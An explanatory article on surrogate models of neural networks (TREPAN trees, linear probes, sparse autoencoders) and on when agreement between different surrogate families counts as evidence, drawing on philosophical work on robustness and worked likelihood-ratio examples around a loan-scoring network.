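# When agreement between different surrogate models is evidence about a neural network

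## What are surrogate families, and what does it mean for them to agree?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. Training sets the weights on the connections between neurons, and a network may have a few hundred weights or many billions. The trained network often predicts well but is very hard to interpret. A bank could print every weight of a network that scores loan applications and still have no idea why it turned down a particular applicant.

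An old way around this is to build a simpler model that imitates the network, called a surrogate, and study that instead. The network it imitates is the target network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists surrogates among the common forms of post-hoc explanation, which are produced after training, sometimes by people who can run the network but have no other access to it. Faithfulness is how closely a surrogate matches its target. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that some of the literature calls this "fidelity". Faithfulness differs from accuracy because a faithful surrogate also reproduces the network's mistakes.

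All surrogates of one form make up a surrogate family. Decision trees, linear models and sparse dictionaries are the main ones here.

### Trees, linear models and sparse dictionaries

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows such a tree from a network. TREPAN labels every training example with the class the network assigns to it, right or wrong, and fits the tree to those labels. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data because each split leaves fewer examples for the next. TREPAN generates new inputs and has the network classify them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases to consider before choosing each split. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in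 the training data, which ignores correlations between features. At each step, TREPAN expands the node where the tree's agreement with the network has the most room to improve, measured as the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network differ.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks, with small networks and trees of at most 15 internal nodes. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples to which the tree and the network assign the same class. It ranged from 85.7% on a DNA-promoter task to 95.9% on congressional voting records. On the promoter task, the tree predicted the correct class more often (87.6%) than it matched the network's prediction.

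Later researchers changed parts of the method. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes a version by Dancey and colleagues that keeps TREPAN's sampling but uses a different tree learner. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) measures fidelity by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and by squared error when the output is a number. So two reported fidelities may be different quantities, even within one family.

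A linear model predicts with a weighted sum. As a surrogate, it can approximate the network's output from the input features, either over all inputs or near one input. It can also take a layer's activations as input, in which case people usually call it a probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer. A probe is an unusual surrogate because it learns to predict labels supplied by people rather than the network's output. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

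The sparse dictionary is the youngest of the three as a tool for large networks. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in a layer's activation space instead. A sparse dictionary is a set of directions of which a few at a time add up to rebuild the activations. The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Each entry of the dictionary, with its activation on a given input, is a latent. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimizes

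$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\lVert h-\mathrm{Dec}(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\Big],\qquad z=\mathrm{Enc}(h).$$

The $\mathbb{E}_h$ is an average over activations from running the network on a large body of data. The first term inside it is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its rebuilt copy. The second term is the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ makes fewer latents active but worsens the reconstruction. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so it would not affect gradient-based training. Decoder directions normally have length one. Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to compensate, without reducing the number of active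 latents. The penalty also shrinks latents that should be strongly active. Newer designs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest latents or by learning a threshold for each latent.

A low loss means that the dictionary rebuilds the activations of one layer closely. The loss does not include the network's output, so a separate check is needed to see whether the network behaves the same with the rebuilt activations in place.

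### The choices that fix a method

A decision tree that sorts patients and a dictionary that reconstructs vectors are hard to compare directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a common scheme, which treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate and describes each method by three choices.

- The questions, as a probability distribution $\mu$ over queries. A query $q$ is any well-defined quantity about the network on given inputs: its output, a layer's activations, or what the output would become if someone forced a certain neuron to zero.
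- The class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, such as all trees with up to 15 internal nodes.
- The measure of error $D$, which compares two answers to the same question.

The risk of a candidate explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs it runs on, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's answer to the question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer. The risk is the average gap between the two answers over questions drawn from the distribution $\mu$, so a lower risk means a more faithful surrogate. For TREPAN, the gap is 0 when the two classes match and 1 when they differ, so the risk is one minus the fidelity. The tree for the heart-disease data had a fidelity of 94.1%, which gives an estimated risk of 0.059.

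Three terms used throughout the subject correspond to parts of this formula. The input distribution is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, used to fit and judge a surrogate. It is part of $\mathfrak{C}$, and the formula averages over it, so the same tree has a different risk when the inputs change. The unit of analysis is what a surrogate's statements are about: input features, neurons, directions in a layer, or weights. It depends mainly on $\mathcal{E}$, because a class of trees over input features contains no statement about layer six. The faithfulness metric scores how faithful a surrogate is, and it depends on both $D$ and $\mu$. Two researchers who both count unequal answers use different metrics if only one of them also examines what happens under intervention.

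| Surrogate | Typical question to the target network | Unit of analysis | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Which class does this input get? | Input features | Share of unequal classes |
| Linear model on inputs | What score does this input get? | Input features | Squared difference |
| Linear probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Directions in a layer | Classification loss |
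| Sparse dictionary | What are the activations at this layer? | Directions in a layer | Squared reconstruction error |

In this scheme, the autoencoder's sparsity penalty is part of $\mathcal{E}$ because it is a preference among dictionaries. No combination of the three choices is correct for every purpose, and researchers can still pick the one that favors the explanation they prefer. The paper recommends that they state their choices so that readers can tell assumptions from findings.

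### Equally good surrogates

The residual risk is the lowest risk that any member of $\mathcal{E}$ reaches. If it is high, the family fits the network poorly. The number of members that reach it still matters when it is low, and *Dead Salmons* works through a case small enough to check by hand.

The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits, which are subsets of the nodes to keep, with the others forced to 0. Suppose we judge a circuit only by whether it matches the network's output on each input. Keeping $A$, $B$, or both gives the right output every time, so three explanations have zero risk. The empty circuit fails when $X$ is 1. Preferring the smallest zero-risk circuit still leaves two, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them, because swapping $A$ and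 $B$ leaves the network unchanged.

Distinguishing these surrogates takes interventions rather than more data, because $X$ has only two values and the surrogates match on both. If we force $A$ to 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only $B$ has no $A$ to force, so it still copies $X$ and is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. The circuit with only $A$ fails in the same way when we force $B$ to 1. Once $\mu$ includes these interventions, only the circuit with both nodes still matches the network.

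Exact ties are rare in practice, so the useful notion leaves some slack. Breiman, a statistician, wrote in 2001 of a "Rashomon effect", in which many models predict about equally well while relying on different features. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a chosen space whose loss is close to the best one's, within a tolerance $\theta$. Carried over to surrogates, the set holds every surrogate whose faithfulness is within a stated tolerance of the best:

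$$R_\theta=\Big\{e\in\mathcal{E}:\ L_\mu(e)\le \min_{e'\in\mathcal{E}}L_\mu(e')+\theta\Big\}.$$

In the example from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), $\theta=0.01$ means staying within one percentage point of the best accuracy. If the best fidelity any small tree could reach on the heart data were 94.1%, this tolerance would include every small tree with at least 93.1% fidelity, and those trees could test different features. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogates in engineering, also warns in its glossary that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of one system.

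If the space mixes several families, the tolerance decides which are included. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. For California house prices, 16 models qualified, all of them forms of gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees. For red wine quality, 27 qualified, from two families that both consist of trees. These models were trained on data and were not surrogates of one network, but the same could happen to surrogates, and a set with only one family allows no comparison across families.

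Trees and sparse dictionaries raise a further problem because no single tolerance can apply to both. A tree is scored by how often its classifications match the network's, and a dictionary by the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. These scores can't be converted into each other. One can get a common score by putting the rebuilt activations into the network, running the remaining layers and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. However, this tests the dictionary on something it wasn't trained to do.

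### Three meanings of agreement

People say that two surrogates "agree" when they make the same predictions, give the same explanations, or support the same claim about the target network. Surrogates agree in one of these senses but not another more often than one would expect.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often classifiers that make the same predictions have different explanations. It compared pairs of these classifiers by how SHAP ranked their input features. SHAP divides a model's output on one input into contributions, one per feature. Over 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Models of the same family agreed far better than a tree-based model and a linear one. This is partly because the contribution of feature $j$ in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the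 average, $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, whatever the other features are, while a tree that splits on education and then on experience produces contributions that depend on both.

This is a preprint by one author, on models trained separately, so it bears only indirectly on surrogates of one network. SHAP values depend only on how a model maps inputs to outputs, which the paper's proof relies on, so two models with identical scores on all possible inputs would get identical rankings. The pairs in the study assigned the same class labels on a dataset, but their scores could still differ, both on that dataset and on other inputs, and those differences can produce different rankings. Surrogates are in much the same position, since they are matched to the network on a sample and unconstrained beyond it.

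Equal explanations do not guarantee support for the same claim either. Spieker and colleagues took pairs of models with the same top-ranked feature and shifted that feature slightly. The two predictions failed to move in the same direction in about 14% of cases on the wine data and 1 to 2% on the housing data. Two models can therefore agree on which feature matters most but disagree on its effect.

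The same list of features can support different claims. Shanklin and colleagues compare several criteria for faithfulness, two of which apply to a list of important words. To test sufficiency, we keep only those words and check that the prediction holds. To test comprehensiveness, we delete them and check that it drops. The two criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The small network above shows why. $A$ alone can produce the output, but removing $A$ changes nothing because $B$ is still there. Two surrogates that both single out $A$ may support the claim that $A$ suffices, or the false claim that the network needs it.

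Conversely, different explanations can support the same claim. A tree with three splits and a linear model with forty weights look different, but both may imply that the network's score falls when an applicant's income falls. This third sense of agreement is the one that matters for learning about the network. Cross-family agreement means that surrogates from different families support the same claim about the target network. The claim must be definite enough that a surrogate could have contradicted it, a standard that "income is important" barely meets.

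### The need for a common vocabulary

A split in a tree might read "income below 30,000", while a sparse dictionary provides something like "latent 4,117 in layer six has an activation of 2.3". Nobody can tell whether these support the same claim without translating one into the terms of the other, or both into a third set of terms.

The usual way to translate a latent is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and name what they have in common. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines that do this. The name depends on which inputs were collected and on the judgment of the person or program that chose it. Another method is to reduce both surrogates to a ranking of input features, as Thackshanaramana did for whole models. A ranking cannot express a rule such as "education counts only for applicants with long experience", so if the network computes such a rule, the translation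 loses it before the surrogates are compared.

Translation can create agreement too. Spieker and colleagues applied both SHAP and LIME to the same 27 wine models. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model around it. With SHAP, about 12% of the pairs differed on the top feature. With LIME, all 27 models, from both families, had the same top feature on essentially every test input. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really does dominate or LIME hides the differences.

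LIME in that experiment is a shared assumption, meaning a choice common to all the models compared that could make them agree whether or not the claim is true. The input distribution, the unit of analysis and the faithfulness metric can also be shared assumptions.

Suppose the bank's analysts have done all this. The tree extracted from the loan network splits first on income. A linear model of the network's scores gives income a large positive weight. A sparse dictionary for one of the middle layers has a latent that is most active on low-income applicants, and switching it off raises their scores. After translation, all three support the claim that the network gives applicants lower scores for low income. The claim may be true, but the same analysis might have found something similar in a network that had learned nothing, so the analysts still have to decide what the agreement tells them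 about the network.

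## Why would agreement be evidence, and must the methods be independent?

The bank's analysts got the same answer from several methods. Scientists were in that position long before neural networks existed, and philosophers have argued for decades about how much such agreement shows. They call a result "robust" when different methods produce it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) traces the idea to Aristotle and to seventeenth-century philosophers, who separated an object's shape from its color. People can both see and feel a shape, but they can only see a color. Shape therefore seemed to belong to the object, while color might be something the observer contributes.

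Mathematical models of populations contain simplifications that their makers know to be false, so a result may come from a simplification rather than from the biology. In 1966 Richard Levins, a biologist who built such models, proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. When the models lead to similar results, he wrote in a widely quoted line, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

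### The reliability formula

Wimsatt backed this up with an argument from engineering. Let each step in a chain of reasoning go wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. The chain holds only if all $m$ steps hold, which has probability $(1-p)^m$. Ten steps with a 5% risk each hold together only 60% of the time. Separate routes to one conclusion behave the other way. If each of $m$ methods fails with probability $p$, the conclusion loses all its support only when every one of them fails:

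$$P(\text{all } m \text{ methods fail})=p^m.$$

If three methods each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Wimsatt saw the same principle in juries and in the Apollo moon missions.

The formula gives the chance, before anyone sees the results, that no method works. The analysts have seen the results and want to know how probable their claim is now. That also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and on how often a failed method supports it anyway. Three broken surrogates would rarely pick the same feature if they picked at random, but if broken surrogates nearly always pick income, their agreement on income is weak evidence.

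The formula also requires the methods to fail independently. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) defines independence relative to the truth. Once we know whether the result holds, learning that one method succeeded doesn't change the probability that another did. If the definition didn't take the truth as given, good methods would never count as independent. Two working thermometers, for example, have similar readings because both respond to the temperature.

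### Illusory robustness

Wimsatt warned that scientists often presume independence on weak evidence and turn out to be wrong. He called the result "illusory robustness" and thought even the best investigators could miss it for a long time. His main example is group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms rather than on individuals. In the 1960s and 1970s, most of the leading theorists doubted that it mattered. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it in 1978, and by Wimsatt's account, nearly all of them predicted significant effects only at extreme parameter values, which should seldom occur in nature.

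Wade had also tested group selection against individual selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles, and group selection prevailed over a wide range of conditions. He then went back to the models and compared their simplifying assumptions. Most differed from model to model, but five were widespread. Every model made at least three of these, and five models made all of them. According to Wimsatt, all five assumptions were biologically unrealistic, and each on its own worked strongly against group selection.

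It is easy to see how some of these assumptions did this. One was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how many new groups they produce. Differences in reproduction affect selection far more than differences in lifespan, so the models left out the stronger force. Another assumption amounted to blending inheritance between groups, which makes new groups close to the average of the old ones and removes the differences that selection would act on. The models also had a single gene location determine the trait, while selection in the beetles acted on traits that depend on many.

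Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt attributes it to their shared habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals. The laboratory experiments on beetles can't establish how much group selection matters in the wild, but they show that it can work under conditions where the models predicted it would not. They also show that the twelve models, though built by different people, provided much less evidence than twelve independent models would have.

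Wimsatt compares this with a problem in psychological testing. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed that different methods of measuring one trait should agree, and that measures of different traits should give different results even when they use the same method. A questionnaire that ranks people identically for honesty and for courage is probably measuring how they fill in questionnaires. Surrogates can fail in the same way, by showing income as important both to the loan network and to a network that ignores income.

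### What one shared assumption costs

A small calculation shows how much a single shared assumption can weaken the evidence from agreement. Take $k$ surrogates and one claim about the target network. With probability $s$, a shared assumption makes all the surrogates support the claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise, each surrogate independently supports the claim with probability $a$ if it is true and $b$ if it is false. For example, income and years in employment may rise together in all the loan applications used to fit the surrogates. Every surrogate could then indicate that the network uses income, even if it responds only to years in employment.

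The surrogates always share some assumption, and $s$ is the probability that a shared assumption has determined the outcome in advance.

If the claim is true, all $k$ surrogates support it in two kinds of case. Either the shared assumption is at work, which has probability $s$, or it is not and each surrogate supports the claim on its own, which has probability $(1-s)a^k$. The same reasoning with $b$ covers the case where the claim is false. The likelihood ratio divides the first total by the second:

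$$\mathrm{LR}_k=\frac{s+(1-s)\,a^k}{s+(1-s)\,b^k}.$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds on the claim after the comparison are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Here are the values for $a=0.9$, $b=0.2$ and $s=0.1$, next to the ratio for fully independent surrogates, which is $(a/b)^k$.

| Surrogates in agreement | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if $s=0$ |
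|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.280 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.829 | 0.136 | 6.10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.107 | 7.05 | 91 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.101 | 6.81 | 410 |
| 10 | 0.414 | 0.100 | 4.14 | 3.4 million |

Suppose the analysts initially gave their claim a 10% chance of being true. Agreement among three independent surrogates would raise that to 91%. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a shared assumption determined the surrogates' answers, the same agreement would raise it to only 44%, so the claim would still be more likely false than true.

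However many surrogates agree, the ratio can't exceed $1/s$, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least $s$. When $a=1$, meaning that surrogates never miss a true claim, the ratio approaches this limit as $k$ grows. With $s=0.1$ it is 9.3 for three surrogates and 9.9 for four, and adding more can't raise it above 10 unless $s$ is reduced.

When $a$ is below 1, the ratio rises and then falls. In the table, the fourth surrogate's support makes the claim slightly less credible than it was after three. If the first three surrogates support a false claim, the shared assumption is responsible in 93% of cases, and it will make the fourth support the claim too. The fourth therefore supports the false claim 94.6% of the time. If the first three support a true claim, the shared assumption is probably not at work, so the fourth has its ordinary chance of missing and supports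 the claim 91.3% of the time. Because the fourth surrogate's support is slightly more likely when the claim is false, it counts slightly against the claim.

A dissenting surrogate can strengthen the evidence for a claim. If three out of four surrogates support the claim, the shared assumption can't have produced their agreement, because it would have made all four support it. The ratio is then $a^3(1-a)/b^3(1-b)$, or 11.4, compared with 6.81 for unanimous support. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) discusses this kind of effect.

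The calculation is crude because it treats the shared assumption as all or nothing. One dissenting surrogate would not rule out a weaker influence that sways most surrogates but not all. The point at which the ratio starts to fall also depends heavily on $s$. With $s=0.01$, three surrogates give a ratio of 41, and the ratio peaks at 58 with five. We can learn $s$ for a real comparison only by designing the comparison to measure the dependence between methods. The ceiling is more dependable because it holds for any values of $a$ and $b$.

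### False models and true claims

Philosophers have disagreed about whether agreement between models is evidence at all. Much of the dispute goes back to Orzack and Sober's 1993 paper against Levins. Kuorikoski and colleagues quote its main argument, which separates three situations. If we know that one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is also true. If we know that all of them are false, or if we don't know whether any is true, Orzack and Sober saw no reason why a joint result should be true. It might only reflect something the models have in common.

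Surrogates are always in the second situation, because a tree with 15 tests and a linear model are both false descriptions of a network with a million weights.

Another objection from Orzack and Sober is that if all the competing models imply a result, data that favor one model over another can't show whether the result is right. They also asked what "independent" could mean for models. Models of one phenomenon are rarely logically independent, and it makes little sense to treat them as random draws from a population of models.

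Michael Weisberg's answer, published in 2006, was to be more modest about what agreement does. His example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. With $V$ for the number of prey and $P$ for the number of predators, the model is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-\alpha VP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=\beta\alpha VP-mP,$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $\alpha$ the rate of attack and $\beta$ the rate at which predators turn food into offspring. The second equation balances when $V=m/(\alpha\beta)$ and the first when $P=r/\alpha$. Over a full cycle, the populations average out at these values. A poison that kills both species raises $m$ and lowers $r$, so on average there are more prey and fewer predators. Weisberg checked whether this surprising result survives changes to the model, such as a limit on how many prey the habitat can feed. It does, and the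 equations show why. The limit changes only the first equation, while the level of the prey comes from the second.

Weisberg described the procedure in four steps: find a result that several models share, find the structure they share, state a conditional that links the two, and look for the conditions under which the link fails. The conditional, which he called a robust theorem, has the form "other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result follows". In Weisberg's view, the procedure identifies such a theorem but doesn't confirm it. Confirmation comes from earlier evidence that equations of this type describe populations well. He called this low-level confirmation, a notion that Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, finds too unclear to settle much. For surrogates, the counterpart would be a record of trees or dictionaries correctly describing networks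 whose workings were already known.

Kuorikoski and colleagues claim more for agreement than Weisberg did. They point out that some parts of a model can be true while others are false. Some assumptions describe the mechanism the modeler cares about, and modelers hope these are realistic. Others only make the mathematics manageable, and everyone knows they are false. If a result survives when modelers replace one of these false assumptions with another, the first assumption was not producing it. The assumptions that the models share then become a better candidate for the source of the result.

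Their case study is about why industry clusters in certain regions. In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman built a model in which a fraction of each shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, which spared him from modeling a transport industry. He also gave consumer preferences a particular mathematical form. Ottaviano and colleagues later replaced both assumptions, using linear transport costs and a different form for preferences, and firms still clustered under the same conditions. The new assumptions were no more realistic than the old ones, but they were wrong in different ways. Both models assumed that goods are costly to move, large producers have an advantage, competition is imperfect, and some activities can relocate while others can't.

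This also answers the objection about testing. If two models fit the data equally well, we need to know which parts produce the result before we can say what the data support, and varying the parts is one way to find out. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that this supplies no new data. The common core's connection to the result matters only if there is some reason to believe the core.

Economists vary the parts of their models they distrust and keep the parts they trust. With surrogates, the worry is about the part that stays the same. The bank's analysts switch the surrogate from a tree to a linear model but use the same loan applications. Agreement then shows that the form of the tree did not produce the claim about income, but the applications still might have.

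### Harris's objection and a reply

Kuorikoski and colleagues wanted to treat models as a special case of Wimsatt's independent methods, so they needed a kind of independence that models could have. They proposed that, given that the result is correct, a modeler's probability of being able to derive it from the core with one set of convenient assumptions should be roughly independent of the probability of deriving it with another set.

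Harris argues that the models fail this independence condition almost by definition, because they are meant to share a core. Suppose we know that a result holds in the world, but not what causes it. If we then learn that a model with a certain core implies the result, we should expect a second model with the same core to imply it too.

She also considers a more favorable case, in which we already know that the core causes the result. The first derivation is then less informative about the second, since we expected both. But models usually also share many convenient assumptions, so one derivation is still informative about the next. Even models that share none of these may make competing assumptions. If at most one formula for how fast predators catch prey is adequate, success with one is a reason to doubt the other.

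This rests on a contrast between models and measuring instruments. Harris imagines stepping on several scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. It would be a strange coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way, but there is no coincidence if she really weighs 300 pounds, because her weight causes the readings. A model of an economy has no such connection to the economy. If several false models imply that industry clusters, the actual clustering of industry doesn't explain why they imply it.

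*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts her two main points, that robust models violate the independence condition and that agreement alone doesn't show a result to be true. But it distinguishes gaining confidence in a result from having high confidence in it. To gain confidence, it is enough that a false assumption might have been responsible for the result and that a new derivation shows the assumption wasn't needed. Harris's own reasoning supports this, since if one derivation from the core makes us expect another, that is because we have come to think the core matters.

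High confidence would require every assumption in the whole family of models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant. The paper calls this absolute independence and expects few families of models to achieve it. Suppose the first model makes the convenient assumptions $A_1$ and $G$, and the second makes $A_2$ and $G$. If both give the same result, then neither $A_1$ nor $A_2$ is necessary for it. But their agreement doesn't test $G$, and if $G$ is false, the result may be false too.

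The distinction is useful, although the first half of the reply is slightly too strong. An assumption can be unnecessary for a result and still produce it. In the small network with nodes $A$ and $B$, neither node was necessary for the output, yet each could produce it. In the same way, $A_1$ might produce the result in one model and $A_2$ in the other, with the core contributing nothing. That would take two errors that happen to lead to the same result, and the possibility of such errors was the reason for wanting independence.

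The likelihood ratios fit this account fairly well. Going from one surrogate to three raised the ratio from 3.25 to 7.05 even though the surrogates were not independent, so agreement can add evidence without independence. Adding a fourth did not raise the ratio further, because it had the same weakness as the first three and could rule out almost none of the possibilities they had left open.

### Schupbach's criterion

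Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account centers on ruling out rival explanations. In his view, the methods need not be independent. A new method adds support if it can distinguish the claim from some rival explanation of the agreement so far.

His example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Einstein later proposed that water molecules were knocking them about, but there were other explanations, including a sexual drive in the pollen. Repeating the observation with more pollen would not have helped to decide between these two explanations, since both predict that pollen moves. But inorganic grains, which have no sexual drive, also move, and this rules out the sexual explanation. Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century varied the particles, the liquid and the way of suspending them, and many of these changes could rule out another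 rival explanation.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sets out the formal version. It measures how well a hypothesis $H$ explains some evidence $E$ by

$$\varepsilon(E,H)=\frac{P(H\mid E)-P(H\mid\neg E)}{P(H\mid E)+P(H\mid\neg E)}.$$

This value is 0 when $H$ does not change the probability of $E$ and approaches 1 when $H$ practically guarantees $E$. A new method then has to meet five conditions.

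- Earlier methods have already detected the result.
- The target hypothesis $H$ and a rival $H'$ both explain those detections.
- The two compete. Either they can't both be true, or $H$ explains nothing further once we accept $H'$.
- $H$ strongly explains why the new method would detect the result, and $H'$ strongly explains why it would not.
- The new method does detect it.

Schupbach proved that whenever all five conditions hold, the new detection raises the probability of $H$. The increase varies by case and may be tiny if nobody took the rival seriously.

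The bank's analysts have three surrogates that agree on income, but they may agree only because income and years in employment go together in the applications. By the criterion, running a second tree algorithm on the same applications would be like testing more pollen. Fitting a surrogate on applications in which income and employment vary separately would be like testing the inorganic grains, because if that is the reason for the agreement, income should lose its importance there. In the earlier numerical example, the ratio was 7.05 after three surrogates. Adding a fourth that shares their assumption lowers it to 6.81, while adding one that is just as reliable but free of the assumption multiplies it by 4.5, to about 32.

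Harris accepts the account for experiments like Perrin's but argues that it fails for many models, using an example from climate science. Clouds are too small for the grid of a global simulation, so modelers use competing approximations for them. Suppose two simulations with different approximations both produce long-run global warming of more than 2 °C from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had argued that the second simulation rules out the rival explanation that the first one's treatment of clouds produced the result.

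Harris says that Schupbach's conditions apply only if $H$ explains why the two simulations agree. The warming itself can't explain this, because it doesn't drive the simulations, so $H$ must also include the claim that both simulations are adequate for the question, and not by luck. Someone who thinks that at most one of the cloud approximations can be adequate gives $H$ a probability of zero. Someone who thinks that the difference between the approximations is irrelevant expects both simulations to give the same result, and then no rival to $H$ can predict a disagreement. Harris concludes that being undecided between these views doesn't help, because one or the other obstacle must apply.

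She illustrates this with a detective who questions people in two rooms. At most one person in Room A saw the murder. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. The agreement in Room B is worthless as evidence because it was certain in advance. In Room A, if the detective knows that one of them is a witness, and person after person names the same suspect without collusion, it becomes more and more likely that the witness is among them. The detective's confidence in that answer should therefore rise. Schupbach's account does not accommodate this, because most of these people are guessing and so no single explanation covers all their answers.

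The step about the undecided person is open to question because Schupbach's conditions are about someone's probabilities. A detective who doesn't know which room she is in can give some probability to an explanation that works only in Room A and some to one that works only in Room B. A second answer could then discriminate between them. The Room A example is more convincing, and it shows that agreement can be evidence without a common explanation, as long as one has reason to think that at least one method in the set is reliable.

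### Dethier on models and experiments

Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, rejects the idea that models need special treatment. A model's output can be evidence, as when astronomers use a model of the solar system to date an ancient eclipse. The rules of probability take no notice of where evidence comes from. For two pieces of evidence $E_1$ and $E_2$ and a hypothesis $H$ with negation $\bar H$, they imply

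$$\frac{P(E_1\&E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1\&E_2\mid\bar H)}=\frac{S(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{S(E_1,E_2\mid\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid\bar H)}.$$

The last two fractions are the two pieces' separate likelihood ratios. $S$ measures how similar the pieces are. It is the probability of getting both divided by the product of their separate probabilities, so it is 1 when the pieces are independent and larger when they tend to occur together.

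In the table's two-surrogate case, each surrogate alone has a ratio of 3.25, and multiplying the two ratios gives 10.6. $S$ is almost exactly 1 if the claim is true, but 1.73 if it is false, because in that case the shared assumption makes the surrogates err together. Dividing 10.6 by 1.73 gives the 6.10 in the table.

In this formula, independence is one value on a scale, and agreement is stronger evidence when the methods tend to err in opposite directions. Suppose two such methods jointly support a false claim only half as often as independent methods would. With $a=0.9$, $b=0.2$ and no shared assumption, their agreement has a ratio of 40.5, compared with 20.3 for two independent methods. A researcher who can choose should look for methods with opposite weaknesses.

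Dethier uses the formula to answer several objections. One is that models of the same thing contradict each other, so at most one can be right. But $S$ is about the models' outputs, and false assumptions can still yield accurate outputs. Newton's mechanics, for example, is strictly false but predicts the positions of the planets very well. Another objection is that models share idealizations. Experiments can also share a flaw, such as a doubtful thermometer, and this weakens the evidence from their agreement in the same way. He suspects that philosophers have compared the most varied experiments with the least varied models.

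He also distinguishes repetition from variation. Repeating an experiment reduces random error but not the instrument's bias. Reducing that bias requires a different instrument. Refitting one tree with fifty random seeds counts as repetition.

Since the formula is a theorem, Dethier and Harris disagree less than they seem to. Harris worries that bad models may agree systematically, which in Dethier's terms means that $S$ is large when the claim is false. Dethier doesn't deny that this happens, but he says that it can also happen with instruments and that one has to examine each case.

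### When the target network is available

Kuorikoski and colleagues defend agreement for situations in which nobody can check the result directly. They say one should run a direct test where one exists. Economists seldom can, but the bank's analysts have the network on a computer. They can lower the income on ten thousand applications, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the scores fall. If the scores do fall, the agreement of three surrogates adds little to what the test has shown, and otherwise the surrogates agreed on something false.

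Being able to test claims directly on the network matters more for surrogates than anything else in the dispute, but direct tests have limits. A test covers only the inputs the analysts tried, some of which may be very odd, such as a surgeon with a cleaner's income. Claims about the inside of the network are even harder to test. To check whether a certain latent makes the network mark down low incomes, the analysts have to switch the latent off. But the latent comes from the same dictionary that suggested the claim, so the test and the surrogate can share an assumption. Agreement is therefore still useful for claims that are too broad or too laborious to test in full, and for deciding which claims to test first.

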